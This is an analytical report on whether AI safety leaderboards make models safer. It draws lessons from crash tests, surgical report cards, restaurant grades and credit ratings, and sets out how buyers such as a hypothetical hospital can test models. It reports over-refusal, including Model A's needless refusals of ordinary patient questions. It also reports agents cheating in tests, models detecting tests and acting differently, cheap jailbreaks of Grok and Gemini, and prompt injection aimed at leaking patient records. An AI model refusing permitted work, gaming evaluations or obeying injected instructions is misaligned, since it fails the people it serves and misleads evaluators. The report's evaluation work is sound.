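Disclosure can help people find safety problems, but a more open company doesn't necessarily have a safer model. Better evidence of safer products would be a safeguard that a developer improved because of a ranking. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 report lists the progress each company has made. Google DeepMind, for example, extended its safety framework to cover manipulation and the use of models inside the company. In that list, the institute doesn't attribute any of the progress to the index, and it notes that companies updated their frameworks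 as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

FAR.AI's July 2026 results would make a better test because they identify specific weaknesses. Its researchers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheaply, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that both developers could fix the problem. Every successful attack belonged to a known class that competitors already defended against. Some of the attacks' building blocks came from public forums, where a person could find them in about fifteen minutes.

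If later Grok and Gemini models resisted the same attacks, the ranking might be one reason, but so might embarrassing press coverage, customers' complaints or ordinary progress. A developer could help identify the cause by saying when and why it began working on the fix. FAR.AI withheld some of its attacks, so it could also test whether the fix stops more than the published ones.

### Crash tests and the passenger's seat

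Car safety ratings can identify safer cars, but they also show how manufacturers can limit their effort to what a publisher measures. In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers, crash-tests new cars and rates them from poor to good. Teoh and Lund (2011), in *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, compared the side-impact ratings with ten years of crash records. After they accounted for differences between vehicles and drivers, they found that a driver struck on the left side was 70% less likely to die in a car rated good than in one rated poor.

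This shows that the test measured something that saves lives, though it doesn't prove that the ratings caused carmakers to build the better cars. A carmaker that redesigned a car only to get a good rating would probably have protected its customers anyway.

In 2012, IIHS introduced a harder frontal test, in which a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour with only the outer quarter of its front, on the driver's side. In *Small overlap gap* (2016), IIHS reported that 13 carmakers had since changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three quarters of those then received a good rating.

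IIHS then ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs. All seven had a good rating on the driver's side, but only one, the Hyundai Tucson, would have earned a good rating on the passenger's side. The Toyota RAV4 would have been rated poor. Its structure was pushed up to 13 inches further into the passenger's space than into the driver's.

Protection for drivers did improve, but carmakers often hadn't extended it to passengers. Buyers who saw a good rating for frontal crashes could easily have assumed that it covered both front seats. IIHS responded by publishing passenger-side ratings from 2017, and 10 of the first 13 midsize cars it rated earned a good rating. These were different kinds of car from the seven in the earlier study, so comparing the two results doesn't directly measure progress.

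AI developers could do the same without being dishonest. If a leaderboard tests chatbots only in English, a developer has more reason to improve refusals in English than in Polish. English speakers would get a safer chatbot, while Polish speakers might see no improvement. As IIHS did, the publisher can add the missing test. But IIHS had only one other side of the car to add, whereas a leaderboard publisher has to choose from hundreds of languages, tasks and kinds of attack.

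### Surgeons who could choose their patients

Hospitals can improve their death rates by saving more patients or by operating on healthier ones. New York began to publish death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in 1992. The states knew that hospitals with sicker patients would have more deaths, so they adjusted for it. In simplified form:

risk-adjusted death rate = (actual deaths / expected deaths) × state average

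Expected deaths depend on how ill the patients were, according to their records.

In the first results, reported by Hannan, Kilburn and colleagues (1994) in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State*, the risk-adjusted death rate fell 41%, from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. The actual death rate fell only about 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%. The rest of the improvement came from the risk adjustment, which relied on records showing that patients had become sicker.

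In *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (1995), Green and Wintfeld found that the share of New York bypass patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% in 1989 to 17.4% in 1991. Doctors may simply have recorded the disease more carefully, but recording more illness lowers a hospital's risk-adjusted death rate whatever the reason. Suppose a hospital's actual death rate, its expected rate and the state average are all 3%, so its risk-adjusted rate is also 3%. If the hospital records more illness and its expected rate rises to 4%, its risk-adjusted rate falls to 2.25%, although no more patients have survived.

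There was still evidence of real improvement. Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) compared elderly bypass patients in New York with those in the rest of the country, without adjusting for recorded illness. Between 1987 and 1992, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationally. But surgeons could have achieved some of New York's decline by turning away the patients most likely to die.

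Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) found a way around this problem for *Is More Information Better?* They followed elderly patients who had been admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they later had surgery. Surgeons can choose whom to operate on, but they can't choose who has a heart attack. The economists then compared the changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states between 1987 and 1994:

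effect of report cards = change in the two states − change in the other states

Dranove and colleagues found that surgeons shifted towards healthier patients after the report cards were published. Bypass patients were about 4–5% less ill than would otherwise be expected, as measured by hospital spending on them in the previous year. Sicker patients were also more likely to be treated at hospitals suited to difficult cases, which was a benefit. Overall, however, costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. The researchers concluded that, at least in the short run, the report cards had done more harm than good.

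A chatbot that refuses difficult questions is in some ways like a surgeon who refuses difficult patients. It gives fewer harmful answers, but it turns away people with a legitimate need. Tests of over-refusal catch some of these cases. A study like Dranove and colleagues' would follow everyone who asked for help, including those who gave up and went to a less careful chatbot. An AI developer can also select its users through business decisions, for example by withdrawing a risky feature from the public version of a model while selling it to selected customers.

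### The restaurant study that didn't hold up

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began to require restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection, although each city could decide when to join. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that customers cared about the grades, with revenue rising by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and falling by about 1% at those with a C. Inspection scores also improved.

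They also compared hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999 and concluded that the grades had reduced Los Angeles's admissions by 20%. For years, this was one of the best-known pieces of evidence that publishing safety information can make people safer.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the result with more data. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades appeared. If an outbreak raises hospital admissions from a normal level of 100 to 125, they will fall by 20% when it ends, whether or not restaurants post grades.

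To test this explanation, they looked at other Southern California counties that hadn't changed their grading. Illness had fallen by about as much there. So the original 20% drop isn't good evidence that grades prevented illness, though the new study doesn't prove that the grades had no effect.

The case is more troubling because diners do seem to have responded to the grades. They chose higher-rated restaurants and restaurants' scores improved, but there is still no convincing evidence that fewer people became ill. People could easily make a similar mistake with AI. If agents cheat less in 2027, after Gray Swan published its results, someone may credit the ranking, but developers might have reduced cheating anyway, perhaps in response to an embarrassing incident in 2026.

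### Ratings that the seller pays for

Credit ratings estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors use them to choose bonds, but since the 1970s the borrowers have usually paid for them. A borrower who dislikes its rating may pay a different agency next time.

Bond rating agencies' switch from charging investors to charging borrowers let economists measure how ratings depend on who pays for them. Moody's was already charging borrowers in the early 1970s, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors paid it. After it began charging borrowers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase came from bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, such as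 those that promised the agency larger fees.

Both agencies had rated the same bonds, so better borrowers can't easily explain the change. It also involved no obvious dishonesty, and investors who looked only at the letter ratings wouldn't have noticed it.

The most expensive failure came later, in the rating of mortgage securities. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of those it had rated triple-A in 2006. The agency's models had underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once, but fees also contributed. The banks that created these securities could adjust them until they just qualified for the top rating, and the agencies had little reason to object.

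### What crash tests have that AI rankings lack

The crash tests worked best of the four cases, and four conditions seem to have helped: people could observe the harm after the sale, the test resembled real use, the inspectors didn't depend on the sellers, and buyers cared about the result. Four cases are too few to prove that all these conditions are necessary. AI safety rankings only partly meet some of them.

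Police and hospitals record most road deaths, so researchers can check whether cars with good ratings protect people. Nobody keeps comparable records for AI. Someone who uses a chatbot to write malware is unlikely to report it, and a company whose agent deletes a file may never tell outsiders. Developers hold the records of how people use their models. The Future of Life Institute's new indicator for serious incidents is a step towards counting real harm, but it depends on publicly reported cases. A company with a billion users and plenty of press attention will probably have more of those than a small company with a worse product. For the gravest risks, such as help with biological weapons, it would be unacceptable to wait for enough incidents to compare models.

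A crash test simplifies a real crash, but it uses the same car that customers buy. AI tests vary much more in how closely they resemble real use. Gray Swan's cheating scenarios are fairly close to an agent's ordinary work, whereas a list of direct requests for weapons recipes has little in common with what most customers ask. The filters around a model may also differ from the ones customers get, and the model may detect the test and behave differently. Some cars have done this too. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

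Some publishers of AI ratings are more independent than others. The Future of Life Institute uses volunteer experts to grade companies and chose them partly because they had no conflicts of interest. Stanford's transparency researchers are mostly academics, although one took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. Gray Swan is closer to a credit rating agency because it sells tests to developers it also ranks, though they don't pay for their rankings. An AI version of the bond study would compare how two publishers score the same models before and after one publisher gains a developer as a client.

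IIHS has an advantage over these publishers because insurers fund it. They lose money when cars are unsafe, so they want the ratings to predict real injuries. Insurers that cover damage caused by AI could have a similar interest, but only if they had to pay for the harms that the rankings measure.

Buyers' response is the hardest condition to judge for AI, because nobody has measured it for safety rankings. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies selling mainly to businesses scored best overall, and that the four of them averaged about five times as many points as the others for disclosing how they built their models. Business customers may be asking for that information, but the top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, also have less to lose than OpenAI or Google if a competitor learns how they train their leading models. The Los Angeles grades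 show that a product may not become safer even when customers respond.

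## How can buyers use rankings without rewarding test preparation?

Buyers can use a ranking to rule out weak models, treat close scores among the rest as ties, and then choose using tests that the developers haven't seen. A developer then gains little from one more point on the public test. This takes more work than picking the top model, and small buyers will probably have to share that work. Evidence supports some of these steps, but nobody has shown that the whole procedure leads to safer purchases.

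### What first place tells a buyer

The top-ranked model is probably good, but its score probably overstates how good it is. Every score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test, and those questions are likely to have suited the model that comes first. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

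Suppose ten models each refuse 90% of harmful requests, and a publisher tests them on 400 prompts. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If these chance variations are independent across models, the top-ranked model will score about 92.3% on average, although it is no safer than the other nine.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect on 14 benchmarks of skills such as fixing software and serving customers. They repeatedly drew a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on it, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the whole benchmark. They then scaled this excess down, because a full benchmark has more tasks and so less noise.

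The resulting correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded 1 point on 7 of the 14 benchmarks. The two largest corrections were on benchmarks with only 50 tasks. A publisher needs about four times as many tasks to halve the effect.

Xu and colleagues also grouped models whose order couldn't be determined from the tasks. On 12 of the 14 benchmarks, the leading group contained several models. On SWE-bench Verified, it contained 13 of the 173 entries. Two of them tied for first with 79.2%, which the correction lowers to 78.3%. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, but seven of those increases were smaller than the correction.

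None of the 14 was a safety benchmark, but the same thing should happen on any test with a limited number of questions, even if the questions are hidden. The correction deals only with luck, so a score can still be too high because of contamination or because a developer published only its best results.

Gaps between neighbours in a ranking are often even less meaningful. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) examined 394 pairs of neighbours on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a capability ranking. In 391 of them, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to count as statistical evidence that it was better, even before allowing for private versions the developer might have tried. One of the three remaining leads would lose its statistical support if the developer had picked the model from three or more versions.

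Rankings based on votes can be just as fragile. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) reports that reversing three of 57,477 Arena votes changed the top model. The researchers searched for the most influential votes, so three random mistakes would be very unlikely to have the same effect.

An invented example shows why a one-point lead may mean nothing. Two chatbots receive the same 400 harmful requests. Model A refuses 368 (92%) and Model B refuses 364 (91%). They behave the same way on 360. Of the other 40, A alone refuses 22 and B alone refuses 18.

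If the models were equally safe, each of those 40 requests would be like a coin toss. Forty tosses give a split at least as uneven as 22 to 18 about 64% of the time, so A's lead is almost no evidence that it is safer. The split would have to reach 27 to 13, a lead of 3.5 points, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Buyers can do this calculation only if the publisher releases results for each question. Otherwise they have to rely on confidence intervals, which some publishers don't give.

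### What each purchase rule blocks

No purchase rule stops every way of raising a score without making the model safer, but different rules stop different ones.

| Purchase rule | Cost to the buyer | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum score | Almost nothing | Spending to overtake rivals that also pass | Tuning for the test to reach the minimum |
| Close scores count as ties | Little, if the publisher gives confidence intervals | Gains from luck and small adjustments | Tuning that raises a score by several points |
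| Several unrelated rankings | A few hours of reading | Tuning for one publisher's test | Test recognition |
| The buyer's own unseen tests | Days or weeks of staff time | Memorised answers and tuning for public tests | Test recognition, and failures too rare for a small test |
| New tests after every update | More staff time for each update | Versions that customers don't get, and later changes for the worse | Changes the vendor doesn't announce |
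| Payment or exit tied to incidents | Legal work, record-keeping and perhaps a higher price | Profiting from a good score that real use doesn't bear out | Harm that nobody reports |

In theory, the main advantage of a minimum score is that it removes the reward for ranking first, but luck still matters near the threshold. On a test with 400 prompts, a model with a true refusal rate of 89% for harmful requests would pass a 90% minimum more than a quarter of the time. If its developer could privately enter five equally good versions and publish the best result, the chance of a pass would rise to about 80%, again assuming that chance affects each result independently. A buyer can guard against this by requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to reach the minimum, though some adequate models would then fail. Setting a separate minimum for each hazard is safer than setting one for the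 total score.

A tie means the test couldn't separate the models, not that they are equally safe, so a buyer who breaks ties on price alone could miss a real difference in safety. On a 50-task benchmark of following instructions, Xu and colleagues put 19 of 81 models in the leading group. The size of the group also depends on how much certainty the buyer wants. On SWE-bench Verified, it grows from 13 entries to 29 if the range of plausible ranks has to cover 99% of the resampled rankings instead of 80%.

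Using several rankings helps only if they test different things. HELM Safety and Microsoft's catalogue both use HarmBench, so a developer that trained a model to refuse HarmBench's requests could do well on both. A buyer should check where the prompts come from before counting two good ranks as independent evidence.

Rankings for particular kinds of work can also make the buyer's own tests cheaper. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) regroups public results by area of banking and finds that models rank quite differently across areas. It suggests using these results as a first filter. If a model does well on IT management but badly on regulation and compliance, for example, the bank can pay for extra tests of compliance alone.

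### Why a buyer's own tests help

The best reason for a buyer to run its own tests is that a model can do well elsewhere and badly on the buyer's task. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a tool from Epic, an electronic health records company, that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When outsiders tested it on other patients, it performed far worse than advertised, scoring 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The tool is not a language model, but a hospital that buys a chatbot faces the same problem if its patients differ from the people in the vendor's tests.

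*CoEval* (2026) describes a way to rank language models for a buyer's own task. It reports that three different models came first across four new tasks. Some of that variety could be luck, since the winner's curse applies here too.

Public scores can still be good enough for drawing up a shortlist. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) compares ways to predict how well small models extract information from medical text. A trial on the task itself predicted accuracy better than two public benchmarks did. But MMLU, the general knowledge exam, still ranked roughly 82% of model pairs correctly, judging by its rank correlation of 0.64 across eight models.

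Like any hidden test, a buyer's test becomes less secret with use, so the buyer should save some questions for later. The buyer should also use half of the questions to choose a model and the other half to estimate its performance, or it will overestimate the winner.

### Contracts that cover updates and incidents

A test result applies only to the version the buyer tested. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026), written for hospitals, includes sample contract wording that requires the vendor to describe each update at least 30 days ahead and put it in the customer's test environment before release. The hospital can delay or reject an update that fails its tests, and the vendor must help it return to the old version if the new one performs worse. The guide also warns that updates can reset security settings to their defaults, so a hospital should check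 that its filters are still on. The Open Contracting Partnership advises public buyers to put rollback and incident procedures in their contracts.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample contract wording gives a vendor two hours to report a critical failure and 24 hours to report others. It includes a minimum accuracy for the hospital and vendor to fill in, and it lets either side end the contract on 30 days' notice of a breach that the other hasn't fixed. The automatic refunds cover downtime but not wrong answers, so a hospital that wants to pay less after dangerous advice would have to add that term itself.

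Vendors may refuse to warrant that their outputs are accurate. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist*, most AI vendors explicitly disclaim any such warranty. A large hospital group may be able to negotiate an exception, but a single clinic probably can't.

Vendors could also game a contract that links payment to incidents, either by making the model refuse more questions to reduce harmful answers or by disputing every incident report. The contract should count needless refusals as failures and specify who decides whether an incident was the model's fault.

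### How a hospital might choose

A hypothetical hospital is choosing among three models to draft replies to patients' messages. Nurses will check the drafts before sending them. The hospital looks at one public ranking for refusing harmful requests. It also looks at a different publisher's public ranking for resisting prompt injection, because a message could contain hidden instructions to reveal another patient's records.

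Before looking at the scores, the hospital decides that a model must refuse at least 90% of harmful requests and that no more than 5% of prompt injection attacks may succeed.

| Result | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (400 prompts) | 96% | 95% | 94% |
| Prompt injection attacks that succeed (500 attempts) | 2.0% | 2.4% | 9.0% |
| Usable replies to 300 ordinary questions | 84% | 93% | Not tested |
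| Emergencies missed in 300 messages | 9 | 6 | Not tested |

Model C fails the limit on prompt injection, although it is only two points behind the leader on refusals. The hospital treats A and B as tied because the differences between their public scores could easily be due to chance.

It then writes 600 test messages modelled on its patients' messages, with all personal details removed. Half are ordinary questions about medicines and appointments. The other half describe emergencies in everyday language. In one, for example, a patient mentions a tight chest while asking to change an appointment. Nurses mark the drafts without knowing which model wrote them. At two minutes each, marking 1,200 drafts takes 40 hours.

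Model B gives usable replies to 279 of the ordinary questions and Model A to 252. Two equally good models would very rarely differ that much by chance. Most of A's failures are needless refusals, such as telling a patient to call a doctor when they only asked whether to take a tablet with food. The difference in missed emergencies, nine against six, could easily be due to chance.

The hospital chooses B. A buyer who went only by the ranking for refusing harmful requests would have chosen A, which may have ranked first because of the same caution that made it less useful to patients. With 1,000 ordinary questions a week, the nurses would have had to write about 90 more replies themselves with A than with B.

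A's developer also learns from this choice that one more point on the public refusal test wouldn't have won the sale, but answering ordinary medical questions properly might have. C's developer learns that it has to do better on prompt injection. It could still tune C for the public test to get below 5%, and C would then reach the hospital's own tests next time.

### The hospital's retest clause

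The hospital then adds a retest clause to the contract. The vendor must give 30 days' notice of any update and provide the new version for testing in the configuration the nurses will use. The hospital will write 600 new messages of the same two kinds. It can keep the old version if the new one gives usable replies to fewer than 270 (90%) of the 300 ordinary questions.

The pass mark is below B's original 93% to allow for chance. An update as good as the version the hospital bought has about a 2% chance of failing, and one whose true rate has dropped to 85% has about a 1% chance of passing. Each retest takes about 20 hours of marking, so retesting four updates a year would take about 80 hours.

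The test is much weaker for emergencies. Suppose the hospital rejects an update that misses more than 12 of 300 emergencies. If the update doubled the true miss rate from 2% to 4%, it would still pass more than half the time. The hospital could test more messages, but it also needs to track what happens in real use.

The hospital therefore asks nurses to record every draft in which the model misses an emergency or needlessly refuses a question. A pharmacist and someone from the vendor review a sample each month. If the rate of either failure exceeds an agreed limit, that month's fee falls by 10%, and after two such months the hospital can end the contract without a penalty. This gives the vendor a reason to care about the model's performance after the sale, but it works only if busy nurses keep recording the failures.

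### When a buyer can't afford its own tests

Many small buyers couldn't do all this. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) lists cost and a lack of technical staff among the reasons some hospitals may skip thorough testing. Hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger groups were more likely to test locally.

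According to ONC, the US government's health technology office, 82% of hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 had checked at least some of it for accuracy, and 74% had checked for bias. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to do so. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) used the same survey in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* and found that about a third of hospitals with predictive models hadn't checked most of them for accuracy or bias, or monitored most of them in use. These figures are for tools that predict outcomes such as a patient's risk of returning to hospital. A chatbot's free-text answers are harder to check, because there is often more than one acceptable answer.

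Even larger organisations often lack somewhere to run the tests. *Most health systems lack dedicated AI testing platforms*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that more than 90% of health systems have deployed AI from outside vendors, but only 44% have a dedicated platform for testing it before deployment.

Sharing the work would greatly reduce how much each hospital has to do. If 20 small hospitals each wrote 30 messages and marked 60 drafts, they could run the same 600-message comparison of two models, and each would spend two hours marking. But a shared test can itself become a leaderboard. If those hospitals bought enough, developers would have a reason to tune for their test, so the group would need new messages for each round. Each hospital should also keep a few messages for itself, in case its patients differ from the others'.

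The US government already shares testing through USAi, a platform where federal agencies try models before they buy. MeriTalk (2026) reported in June that more than 25 agencies were using it and that GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year. GSA plans to charge agencies, and if the charge is the same for all of them, the smallest could again struggle to afford testing.

Public test bodies can provide expertise that small buyers don't have. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation's work with GSA will include guidelines for testing models before deployment and tools for measuring their performance afterwards. A rural hospital can't use USAi, but it could benefit from the guidelines and tools if the center publishes them.

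Small buyers can pool incident reports too. In August 2026, ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). A clinic with one strange failure may not know whether the model or its own settings caused it, but ten similar reports from different clinics would point to the model.

Insurers could also take on some of the testing. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC, a startup that insures AI agents, hopes to follow the insurers who helped create safety tests for electrical appliances and cars. The voice software company ElevenLabs, for example, has an insurance policy based on AIUC's standard, AIUC-1. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, in areas including privacy, security and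 reliability.

A certificate is still a kind of minimum score, so developers can prepare for it. An insurer that earns fees from certifying vendors also has a reason to pass them. Before relying on a certificate, a buyer should ask which agent and version it covers, who chose the auditor, and whether the insurance policy pays the customer or only protects the vendor.

A clinic that can't join a group or negotiate a contract can still set minimum scores, ignore small differences and test models on 50 of its own questions. Fifty questions would usually reveal a model that fails on a third of the clinic's ordinary work, whatever its public rank. They wouldn't reliably distinguish between the hospital's Models A and B, and a model that gave no dangerous answers in the test could still plausibly give one about 6% of the time.
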